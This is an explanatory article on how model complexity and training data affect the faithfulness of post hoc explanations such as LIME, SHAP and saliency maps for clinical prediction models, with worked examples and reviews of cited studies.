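# How model complexity and training data affect the interpretability of black-box models

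## What does it mean to explain a black-box model?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that takes facts about a patient, such as age, laboratory results or a scan, and estimates something not yet known. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) lists the usual targets: whether the patient has a disease, whether a severe outcome will follow, and how the patient will respond to a treatment. Developers build the model from past patients whose outcomes are already known. Most of these patients' records form the training set, and a fitting procedure adjusts the model until its outputs are close to the recorded outcomes. The developers hold back the remaining records, called the test set, to measure how well the finished model predicts outcomes for patients not used in the fitting. A stricter check uses patients from another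 hospital or period.

Some of these models a person can read. Logistic regression, the workhorse of clinical risk scoring, gives each input one weight and adds up the results:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here p is the predicted risk, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. The whole model is short enough to write on an index card. If smoking has a weight of 0.7, it roughly doubles the predicted odds, whatever the patient's other inputs are.

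A boosted-tree ensemble is hard to understand even though each of its trees is simple. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no splits, and boosting adds up hundreds of small trees, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier ones. A reader can follow any single tree without knowing how the whole ensemble treats, say, a potassium level of 5.8. A neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, is no easier to understand. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, show the contrast with a linear model using school grades from Portugal. Their linear model predicts a pupil's mathematics grade as 10.46, plus 0.77 for each point by which the Portuguese grade exceeds the average, and both numbers are easy to interpret. A three-layer network reduces the mean squared error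 on test data from 16.0 to 8.9, though some of the improvement may come from using all the available attributes instead of one. But a large weight in the network's first layer may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

A predictive model is a black box if a person reading it cannot follow how it gets from inputs to output. The usual remedy is a post hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the trained model's predictions. In medicine, most of these explanations are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution to a prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from interpretability, which they treat as a property of the model itself. Adding a chart of contributions to a neural network does not make the network itself easier to read.

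### LIME: a simple model around one patient

One way to explain a black-box model is to fit a simple model, called a surrogate, to its outputs, either across all its inputs or near one case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME requires only the ability to run the black-box model, not access to its internals.

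1. LIME rewrites the case as a list of simple components that are present or absent. In a text these are words; in an image they are patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies by switching off random components.
3. It runs the black-box model on each copy and stores the prediction.
4. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with distance from the original case.
5. It fits a linear model to these weighted predictions, allowing only a few inputs, and reports the coefficients.

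For tables of numbers, which is what most clinical records are, the method samples around the standardised values of the case, as Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, describe it. The whole procedure amounts to solving one problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

In this formula, f is the black-box model, x is the case, and g is a candidate explanation from a family G of simple models. The function π_x measures closeness to x; Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a distance and the width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The loss L sums the squared differences between f and g over all the copies, weighting each copy by its closeness to x. Ω penalises the complexity of g, and in their version it becomes infinite once g uses more than K inputs. So LIME fits the linear model that best matches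 the black box near this patient while staying short enough to read.

The loss L measures infidelity. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, and it can be local or global. An input that dominates the prediction for one patient may hardly matter across the whole ward. To test local fidelity, Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews, so that each prediction depended on at most ten known words. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words. This was an easy test, since a person could have read the models directly. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that when a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

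Because LIME's copies are random, two runs on the same patient and the same model can return different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to this noise because distant copies get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagrees and treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The objection seems right, since giving distant copies little weight does not control which nearby copies happen to be drawn. This is a problem of stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the case, the training sample or the random seed changes slightly. Stability does not guarantee fidelity to the model, because a method that returned the same list for every patient would be perfectly stable.

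### Shapley values and SHAP

A second family of attributions comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on this value, treating the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

Let v(S) be the model's average output when one knows only the inputs in the set S. The contribution of input i is

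φᵢ = sum over all sets S that leave out i of [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where n is the number of inputs and s the number of inputs in S. The difference at the end is the change in the expected prediction once input i becomes known. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, that share is one third when i comes first, one third when it comes last, and one sixth for each of the two sets that place a single other input ahead of it.

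Contributions of this kind always obey a sum rule:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − baseline

The baseline is v(∅), the average prediction without any information about the patient. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy the sum rule and two further conditions: an absent input gets zero credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input's effect stays the same or grows. This result holds only after someone has decided how to define v(S), a decision that Sarpong and Commey regard as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. The result therefore does not prove that SHAP gives the correct explanation, although people sometimes read it that way.

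Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so SHAP fills them in from a set of reference cases, called the background data, and averages the predictions. A different set of reference cases can give a different explanation. SHAP also usually has to approximate, because there are too many subsets of inputs to evaluate; thirty inputs have more than a billion. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, samples subsets and solves a weighted regression much like LIME's, but with a different weighting rule. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) adapts SHAP to tree ensembles.

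### An attribution checked by hand

The arithmetic is short for a model that only adds. An invented score for hospital readmission risk adds half a point for each decade of age, one point for each admission in the past year, and two points for diabetes. In the background data, the average age is 60, the average number of admissions is one, and a quarter of the patients have diabetes. The patient being scored is 80, has had three admissions, and does not have diabetes.

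| Input | Weight | Patient | Background average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in decades | 0.5 | 8 | 6 | +1.0 |
| Admissions | 1 | 3 | 1 | +2.0 |
| Diabetes | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Total | | score 7.0 | baseline 4.5 | +2.5 |

Revealing the patient's age raises the expected score from the baseline of 4.5 to 5.5. Revealing admissions then raises it to 7.5, and revealing the absence of diabetes lowers it to 7.0. If diabetes is revealed first, the score falls to 4.0, then rises to 6.0 with admissions and 7.0 with age. Each input moves the score by the same amount in either order, so averaging over orders changes nothing, and each contribution is the input's weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. Lundberg and Lee give the same formula for linear models. They also give the model's constant term as the baseline, which is correct only if every input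 averages zero. The constant in this score is 0, and adding the three contributions to it gives 2.5 instead of the patient's score of 7.

Images need a different technique because a single pixel means nothing to a reader. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) proposed the saliency map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They compute the derivative of the network's score for a class, such as pneumonia, with respect to every pixel, which requires one backward pass through the network. The size of each derivative sets the brightness of the corresponding pixel in a new picture, so small changes to the brightest areas would move the score most. This method treats the network as linear near the image, and it measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. In the readmission score, the derivative for diabetes is +2 for everyone, but the contribution for this patient is −0.5. Carmichael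 and Scheirer object to using gradients as the true answer for attributions because a gradient and a contribution can have opposite signs.

### What "complex" can mean

People call a model complex for several reasons, which don't always occur together. The most obvious is that it has many inputs. A score that adds up 300 laboratory values has a simple structure, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can take in hundreds of contributions, even when they can see every weight.

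Another measure of complexity is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), researchers often use size to measure interpretability, such as the number of rules, the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero coefficients. This makes sense when a person reads the model directly. Size matters less for LIME or Kernel SHAP because both methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they can't distinguish between two networks of very different sizes that compute the same function.

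These methods do respond to the shape of the function, including interactions between its inputs. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) uses a definition in which two inputs interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other, as when a drug dose raises predicted risk only in patients with failing kidneys. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) describes measuring interaction as the fraction of variance that the separate effects of the inputs cannot explain.

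The other part of a model's shape is its curvature. The decision boundary is the set of cases where the predicted risk equals the threshold for action. This boundary is a straight line or flat plane for logistic regression on the raw inputs, and closer to a jagged staircase for boosted trees. A model can be curved without any interaction between inputs. For example, if both low and high potassium raise the predicted risk, the model is curved in potassium alone. When Carmichael and Scheirer generate artificial models to test explanation methods, they control sparsity, order of interaction, non-linearity and size separately, so they can see which ones make explanations worse.

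### Right records and right people

"Bad data" is a similarly loose phrase, since it can refer to poor data quality or poor representativeness. Data quality is how accurate the records are, including blood pressure readings, diagnosis codes and patient outcomes. Representativeness is how closely the people in the training set match those on whom the model will be used. A research hospital may keep accurate records of patients who are younger and healthier than those at the clinic that buys the model. A local registry may cover the right population but record a tenth of the diagnoses incorrectly.

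The two faults can look the same in the data. If average systolic pressure at a new hospital is eight points lower than in the training set, its patients may be healthier or its cuffs may read low. Wan and colleagues make this point about "domain shift", a machine-learning term that in their analysis corresponds to both measurement error and measurement bias. They note that comparing the distributions of the predictors or outcomes does not reveal the source of the shift. The source matters because hospitals can recalibrate a cuff, but a training set with the wrong people in it needs data from other people.

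### Three questions about any explanation

Freiesleben and colleagues complain that interpretability research often conflates auditing a model with learning about the world. Retraining raises another issue, so anyone given an explanation has three questions to ask.

- Is it true of the model? This is a question about fidelity to one fixed model, and analysts can investigate it by running that model, without new patients.
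- Would a retrained model give the same explanation? Developers can find out by fitting the model again on other samples or with other random seeds.
- Is it true of the patients? No amount of querying the model can settle this, because the evidence has to come from outside it.

For one type of explanation the separation is exact. A partial dependence curve shows a model's average prediction as one input runs through its range while the other inputs keep the values they have in the data. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compare the curve that an analyst computes with the curve of the true relation, and split the expected squared error into parts:

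error = bias² + variance across retrained models + variance from estimating the curve on finite data

When the analyst computes the curve on held-out data, estimation variance is its only source of error relative to the fixed model, and this variance shrinks in proportion to the number of cases. The variance across retrained models belongs to the question about retraining. The bias is the systematic difference between what such models learn and how the outcome really depends on the input, and drawing the curve from a larger sample does not reduce it. Heiß and colleagues derive this split for partial dependence and one related type of curve. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) makes a matching distinction for SHAP importance, between the explanation of one fixed model and the average explanation over models refitted on different training data. "True" in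 these formulas refers to the process that generated the data. If the patients the model is used for come from a different population, the difference adds an error that none of the terms includes.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) explain in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that SHAP itself has versions suited to different questions. The interventional version fills in unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, while the observational version uses values that are plausible given the known ones. Their example is the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with every input equal to 1 and every average equal to 0. The interventional contributions are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8 and equal variance, the observational contributions are 1, 2.4 and 2.6, because each of the correlated inputs carries information about the other.

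The choice between the interventional and observational versions depends on what the user wants to explain. A loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model. In a loan-default model, Chen and colleagues set applicants' inputs to the average in order of attributed importance, and the interventional order lowered the predicted risk much faster than the observational order. A biologist may instead use a model to learn about genes. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 than the interventional ranking did.

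A mortality model from the same work shows that an accurate explanation of a model can be a poor guide to patients' actual risks. Chen and colleagues used data on 25,535 people from a US national health survey to predict death within five years, with a linear model of age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The model performed reasonably well on test data, giving a person who died a higher risk than one who survived about 77 per cent of the time. Because the model is linear, the interventional attribution for blood pressure is just its weight times the patient's difference from the average, and it describes the model exactly. The weight is negative, so for a patient with high blood pressure, the attribution shows the pressure lowering the predicted risk of death.

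That explanation describes the model correctly, but it is false as a description of what high blood pressure does to the patient, since hypertension is an established cause of stroke and heart disease. The weight reflects an association in the survey with the other three inputs held fixed. An illness that both lowers blood pressure and shortens life could produce a weight with this sign. A more exact attribution method would not help, because the attribution is already accurate about the model.

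## Why is a more complex model harder to explain faithfully?

Because the mortality model was linear, one number could describe the effect of blood pressure exactly. SHAP and LIME still give one number per input for a boosted ensemble or a neural network, but in those models an input's effect can depend on the other inputs and on its own starting value.

### One number for a joint effect

An invented model predicts the risk of a serious bleed from two yes-or-no factors, an anticoagulant drug (a) and a recent stomach ulcer (b):

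f(a, b) = 0.05 + 0.10a + 0.10b + 0.40ab

The predicted risk is 5 per cent with neither factor, 15 per cent with either one alone and 65 per cent with both. The two separate effects would add up to a risk of 25 per cent, and the interaction between the factors adds the other 40 percentage points.

SHAP can explain the prediction for a patient with both the drug and the ulcer by comparing it with a baseline of 0.05, the prediction for a patient with neither. Revealing the drug first raises the prediction by 0.10, from 0.05 to 0.15. Revealing it after the ulcer raises the prediction by 0.50, from 0.15 to 0.65. SHAP averages the two increases and gives the drug 0.30. The ulcer gets 0.30 by the same arithmetic, and the two contributions add up to 0.60, the difference between 0.65 and the baseline.

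This calculation is correct, but a doctor is likely to ask how the prediction changes when a single factor changes, and that change is not 0.30 for any patient. If the patient stops the drug, the model's prediction falls by 0.50. If someone without an ulcer starts the drug, the prediction rises by 0.10.

LIME has the same problem. If it gives equal weight to the four possible patients, its linear surrogate is −0.05 + 0.30a + 0.30b. This surrogate is off by 0.10 for every patient and predicts a negative risk for the patient with neither factor. Drawing more copies would not help, because no linear formula fits all four predictions exactly.

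The background data also affect SHAP contributions less predictably than in a linear model. If half of the background patients take the drug and half, independently, have had an ulcer, SHAP gives each factor 0.20 instead of 0.30. A linear model's contributions change with the background too, but dividing a feature's contribution by the patient's difference from the background average for that feature always returns its weight. In the bleeding model, the same division gives 0.30 with the first background and 0.40 with the second.

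The gap widens when more inputs act together. Suppose the predicted risk rises by 0.50 only in patients who have all five of certain factors. SHAP assigns each factor 0.10. But removing any one factor from a patient with all five would lower the predicted risk by the whole 0.50, and adding one to a patient with none would not change it.

A functional decomposition makes it possible to measure how much of a model behaves like this. It writes the model as a sum of parts, starting with the effects of single inputs and going on to pairs and larger groups:

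f(x) = constant + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

A model's predictions can be split into parts for single inputs, pairs of inputs and larger groups, where each part contains only the effect that the smaller parts don't account for. A model with 30 inputs has 30 single-input parts and up to 435 pair parts, plus any for larger groups, but an attribution gives only 30 numbers, one per input. When the inputs are independent, a sum of single-input effects can reproduce all of the variance in the predictions except the share that comes from pairs and larger groups.

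In the bleeding model, the interaction's share of the variance depends on how common the factors are among the patients. It is 18 per cent if each factor is present in half of them, 27 per cent if each is present in a tenth, and only 3 per cent if each is present in nine tenths. The formula is the same in all three cases, so a low share reported for one population may not hold for another. The share is also an average over patients, and an additive explanation that captures 82 per cent of the variance still gives 0.30 to the patient whose risk would fall by 0.50.

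### How near is "near this patient"?

LIME needs the model to be linear only in the region around one patient. Someone has to decide how large that region is, and if the model is curved or jagged, the decision can change the explanation.

Suppose a boosted-tree model predicts the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm from potassium, in millimoles per litre. The predicted risk is 0.10 below 5.5, 0.40 between 5.5 and 6.0, and 0.30 above 6.0, where the training set had only a few patients, most of whom did well. The patient's potassium is 5.9. The table gives the slope of the straight line that best fits the model's predictions for the altered copies, which are spread evenly on both sides of 5.9.

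| Copies reach this far from 5.9 | Slope of the surrogate | Share of the variation it captures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | exact (no variation) |
| 0.2 | −0.28 | 56% |
| 0.5 | +0.02 | under 1% |
| 1.0 | +0.11 | 33% |
| 2.0 | +0.07 | 52% |

Depending on the width of the neighbourhood, the explanation shows potassium having no effect on this patient's risk, lowering it or raising it. All five slopes are correct least-squares fits to the same model. The narrowest neighbourhood has perfect fidelity but gives the least useful explanation, because the patient's potassium is the only reason the prediction is 0.40 instead of 0.10. Choosing the width with the best fit would therefore select the explanation in which potassium has no effect.

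Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, connect this problem to the complexity of the model. As a function becomes more complex, a linear surrogate can match it only in smaller and smaller neighbourhoods. They measure the mismatch by

neighbourhood error = average of ( g_x(x′) − f(x′) )²

where g_x is the surrogate built around case x, and x′ is a point drawn near x. They prefer a mirrored version, in which a real case serves as the test point and the surrogates come from points near it. Their reason is that the mirrored version depends less on how the model behaves away from real data.

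Small neighbourhoods have another drawback when the surrogate is fitted to real cases instead of synthetic copies. A tiny neighbourhood contains few cases, so the surrogate can fit them closely but fail on the next patient. Nagarajan and Li tested this with neural networks on standard regression datasets. As they widened the neighbourhoods, the error on unseen cases came closer to the error on the cases used for fitting, but the fit got worse. Changing the width cannot remove this trade-off, so to avoid it a hospital would have to collect data from more patients or use a model that is linear over a wider range.

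In *Pitfalls of Local Explainability in Complex Black-Box Models*, Maratea and Ferone (2021) argue that when a very simple surrogate approximates a far more complex model, the region where it holds might shrink to a single point. They add that surrogates are least reliable where data are sparse and near the boundary between classes, which is where doctors most want an explanation. Groups with few patients in the training set could therefore get less reliable explanations. The paper reports no experiments, and it measures complexity by the number of free parameters, which affects LIME only if it changes the shape of the function.

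### Why gradients of deep networks are noisy

A saliency map uses the gradient, which exactly describes how the model's output responds to an infinitely small change in the input. The map's usefulness therefore depends on how far from that input the gradient stays the same.

In a deep network, the slope (or gradient) may change with even a tiny change in the input. Many networks use a non-linear step called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases, like a folded sheet of paper. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at each crease.

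Adding layers can multiply the creases very quickly. Two ReLUs can form a tent, whose output rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the input range and falls back to 0 over the second. Feeding that output into another tent produces two peaks. After ten layers there are 512 peaks and 1,024 straight pieces, with slopes alternating between +1,024 and −1,024, although the output stays between 0 and 1. Changing the input by one thousandth can reverse the sign of the gradient. A single layer with the same 20 ReLUs can make at most 21 pieces. Training is unlikely to produce this exact pattern, but it shows how a deep network can have moderate outputs and wildly varying gradients. Such gradients are usually called "shattered", a term from *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017).

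Curvature also lets someone change an explanation on purpose. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) describes barely visible changes to an image that turn its explanation map into an arbitrary target picture, while the network's class probabilities stay approximately the same. The map can change by at most an amount proportional to the curvature of the network's output surface and to the distance between the original and altered images, so on a flat surface it can't change at all. A stable prediction is therefore not evidence of a stable explanation. Because these alterations are deliberate, however, they don't show how often ordinary differences between two scans have the same effect.

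### Predictions for patients who do not exist

LIME and SHAP run the model on altered cases, and many of these could not be real patients. An explanation of a prediction for a pregnant woman of 30 may use the model's output for a pregnant woman of 80. According to *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025), this happens because LIME does not check whether its altered cases resemble any real record, and the common sampled version of SHAP mixes the patient's values with those of other people.

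The training set contains no outcomes for impossible patients, so fitting the model does not ensure sensible predictions for them. Suppose a hospital's records always show a diabetes diagnosis and a diabetes prescription together. Three models all predict a risk of 0.10 for patients with neither and 0.50 for patients with both. They differ only on patients with just one of the two, whom the hospital has never seen. Using a patient with neither as the baseline, SHAP explains the prediction of 0.50 as follows.

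| Model | Risk with diagnosis only | Risk with prescription only | Contribution of diagnosis | Contribution of prescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the diagnosis alone | 0.50 | 0.10 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Needs both | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Erratic on unseen cases | 0.90 | 0.00 | +0.65 | −0.25 |

No test on the hospital's own patients could tell these models apart, yet the prescription's contribution is zero, +0.20 or −0.25 depending on the model. Each attribution is faithful to its model, but that includes the model's behaviour on patients who do not exist, which accounts for most of the explanation in the erratic model.

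Linear models share this weakness when two inputs always coincide, but they need less data to overcome it. A few patients with only the diagnosis would determine a linear model's prediction for patients with only the prescription, because the two predictions have to add up to 0.60. A flexible model can treat every combination separately. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, a linear model has 31 numbers to determine, while an unrestricted function has more than a billion. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) makes a similar point for continuous inputs, that fixing a function on the surface where the data lie leaves its slopes free in the directions that lead away from that surface.

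In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) report this problem in a vision transformer, a neural network that divides an image into patches, trained to detect brain tumours. The model correctly labelled one scan as showing a tumour, but when they blacked out patches away from the tumour, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. An attribution method that relies on such masking could attribute the diagnosis to healthy tissue.

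This distortion is called missingness bias. Sridhar and colleagues measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and clean inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies are equal. A high value means that masking shifts the model's predictions towards particular classes. The measure can miss changes in the predictions for many individual patients, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall frequencies.

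Their remedy leaves the model unchanged and passes its class scores z through a linear correction, Wz + b, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match the model's predictions on the clean originals. With two classes, the correction has only six parameters. They tested it on scans, medical exam questions and tables of clinical data, using XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, for the tables. It consistently reduced the bias and often did as well as retraining the model. On the brain scans, the inputs that LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved the model's prediction better on their own after the correction.

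The masking is random, so it sometimes covers the tumour itself, and even then the correction pushes the prediction towards "tumour". This could hide some of the real effect of removing the evidence. The explanation also now describes the model together with its correction, so a hospital that runs the model without the correction would be reading about a slightly different system.

Li and Ting avoid altered cases altogether. Their method, DFAX, uses only real records and the model's predictions for them. The score for an input is

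score = density of the patient's value among cases with the same predicted class − density of that value among all other cases

A high score means the value is typical of patients who get this prediction and unusual among other patients. Li and Ting compared DFAX with five other methods on ten datasets of tables, text and images. They replaced the inputs each method ranked highest with random values and recorded how quickly the model's confidence fell, then restored them and recorded how quickly confidence recovered. On the second measure, where higher is better, DFAX averaged 0.77 and SHAP 0.55, while a random ranking scored 0.58. But on a diabetes dataset with 520 patients and 16 inputs, the best existing method did about as well as DFAX.

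The comparison is odd because it replaces inputs with random values, which creates the kind of unrealistic case that DFAX is meant to avoid. Li and Ting reply that their rule applies to building an explanation, not to testing one. Their position is consistent, but the test still measures how the model behaves on inputs unlike the data, and strong missingness bias in the model could distort the result.

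DFAX also scores each input separately. Suppose a model predicts disease when a patient has exactly one of two factors, and each factor is present independently in half of the patients. Each factor is as common among positive predictions as among negative ones, so DFAX gives both a score of zero, although the model uses nothing else. In the diabetes example, DFAX would give the same scores for all three models because their predictions on real patients are identical. Using only those predictions protects the explanation from erratic predictions on impossible patients, but it also means DFAX can't be used to predict what would happen if a hospital's pharmacy system went down and every prescription field went blank.

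### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Mathematicians can prove some of these limits for whole families of models. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who wants to know how the model behaves near one patient. For example, the user might have to decide from the attribution alone whether the predicted risk rises or falls as potassium goes up slightly.

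Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising a falling prediction, and specificity the chance of recognising a rising one, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem is

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each and reaches the limit. The theorem applies to any method that obeys the sum rule and that, when a model has no interactions, explains each input as if it stood alone. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the case. The theorem also requires continuous inputs, some background data outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a family of models rich enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size meet that last condition, but linear models do not.

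Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a model can have any chosen behaviour near a patient together with any chosen attribution. They do this by changing the model far from the patient. If potassium is the model's only input, its SHAP value is the patient's prediction minus the average prediction over the background data. Suppose the patient's predicted risk is 0.30 and rising with potassium, and the background average is 0.20, so the SHAP value is +0.10. If the model's predictions for patients with very different potassium levels are raised until the average is 0.40, the SHAP value becomes −0.10, although the model's predictions near this patient haven't changed.

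A contribution of zero therefore does not show that the model ignores an input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who analyzed clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. If such a reading is used to decide who may enter a trial, a patient's treatment could depend on an inference that the method doesn't support. The gradient is noisy, but unlike Shapley values, it can always determine whether the prediction responds to a small enough change.

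A guarantee about the worst-case model may not reflect how well attributions work on ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied those. They first considered the simple curves axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, and proved that under mild conditions the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and explained 20 test cases per dataset. To find how the model actually behaved, they changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and ran the model again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at finding the direction in which to change an input and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

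The direction test is weaker evidence against SHAP than it appears. Bilodeau and colleagues treat a larger contribution as evidence that increasing the input will raise the prediction. But even in a linear model, the contribution and the slope have opposite signs whenever the patient's value is below the average, as happened with diabetes in the readmission score. The test would therefore fail for about half of the patients. This is a real problem for anyone who reads SHAP values this way, as some published work cited by Bilodeau and colleagues does, but it is not evidence about complexity. The sensitivity test avoids the problem with signs because it uses only the size of the contribution.

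*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) identifies a different kind of limit, proving that ordinary attributions cannot represent some extremely simple functions containing a single group of correlated inputs. Attributions can evidently fail even without the rich family of models that Bilodeau and colleagues assume. The paper proposes giving a group of inputs one score instead of dividing it among the members. In the bleeding model, a group containing the drug and the ulcer would get 0.60, the amount the prediction falls when both are removed.

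Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what the explanation is for, then running the model repeatedly to answer that question directly. For example, a doctor who wants to know what the model predicts if a patient stops the anticoagulant can change that input and read the new prediction. This takes one extra run and returns 0.50 without any averaging. The result still describes only the model, and the changed input has to describe a plausible patient.

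### How hard is an explanation to compute?

Running the model again can answer one question about one input, but other questions require a search through many combinations of input values. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) analyze how the worst-case computing time for such questions grows with the size of the problem, and how this growth depends on the type of model. They consider models that turn yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no decision.

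| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear model with a threshold | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of changes that would reverse it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | NP-complete | fast | harder still |
| Does a given set of inputs settle it? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs known, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

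"Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For the other entries, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The network is never easier to explain than the other two models, which supports the common view that networks are harder to explain. Neither trees nor linear models are easier to explain overall.

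Dividing the count in the last row of the table by the number of ways to fill in the unknown inputs gives the model's average decision when only some inputs are known, if all the combinations are equally likely. SHAP uses this average as v(S) in the Shapley formula. Counting is hard even for a linear model, but only because of the threshold. Each input's contribution to a linear risk score takes one multiplication, but its contribution to the decision "treat" or "do not treat" is much harder to compute. However, Barceló and colleagues show that the count can be approximated quickly for linear models, though not for networks under standard assumptions.

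In Barceló and colleagues' analysis, depth also makes networks harder to explain. Under a standard but unproven type of assumption, and with limited weight precision, finding the smallest input change that reverses a decision is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The result does not show that 7 layers are harder than 6. They stress that they analyse worst cases and that their definition does not capture everything people mean by interpretability.

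Boosted trees are the clearest case of a complex model that takes little compute to explain. The tree column covers single trees, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines when explanations of ensembles can be efficient. An ensemble's raw score is the sum of its trees' scores, so each input's SHAP contribution is also a sum over trees. A tree with four levels of splits has at most 16 leaves, and each leaf depends on at most four inputs. For 300 such trees, the tree-specific version of SHAP can compute exact values quickly by working through at most 4,800 leaves instead of every subset of the inputs.

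Computing SHAP values exactly removes the error from sampling subsets, which Kernel SHAP cannot avoid on a large problem, but the exact values still don't show interactions between factors. The bleeding model is itself a small tree, and exact SHAP still gives each factor 0.30.

### A benchmark on 32 datasets

If complexity makes explanations less faithful, the effect should appear when researchers explain simple and complex models trained on the same data. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) collected much of the data needed for this comparison. They trained logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and XGBoost on 32 datasets. They explained selected test cases with LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one input at a time with its average and records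 the change in the prediction. They then scored the explanations for faithfulness, robustness to small changes in the input, and how widely they spread importance across the inputs.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy has little to do with the quality of its explanations. They suggest that the complexity of the model's decision boundary matters more, and that the boundary's complexity depends on the dataset's.

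The tables from Pereira and colleagues cannot support the claim about decision boundaries, because they did not measure the shape of any boundary. The tables group results by F1 score, a measure of predictive accuracy that combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. Each group pools logistic regression with the two tree ensembles, so a reader cannot tell whether explanations of XGBoost were less faithful than explanations of logistic regression. The groups also contain different datasets, so a difference between groups may come from the number of inputs, the kind of data or the mix of models.

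The strongest relationship they report is a correlation of 0.71 between the number of inputs in a dataset and the spread of the explanation. They measure spread by entropy:

spread = − Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the total credit that goes to input i. Entropy is greatest when every input gets an equal share, and it then equals the logarithm of the number of inputs. The maximum is 1.39 for their smallest dataset, with 4 inputs, and 7.48 for their largest, with 1,776. An explanation method that divided the credit equally every time, without looking at the model, would therefore produce a strong correlation on these datasets. Dividing each entropy by its maximum would remove the built-in part, and the size of what remains is unknown.

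An explanation can also be unfaithful because it is fitted to too few samples. Pereira and colleagues gave LIME and Kernel SHAP 200 altered copies of each case, regardless of the number of inputs. With 1,776 inputs, a linear surrogate has far more coefficients to estimate than copies to estimate them from, so even a linear model could get a poor explanation. The highest spread of credit across inputs that they report for Kernel SHAP is 7.19, which almost certainly comes from this dataset, where it would be 96 per cent of the maximum. Credit spread that evenly may mean that the model uses all its inputs, but noise would also produce this pattern.

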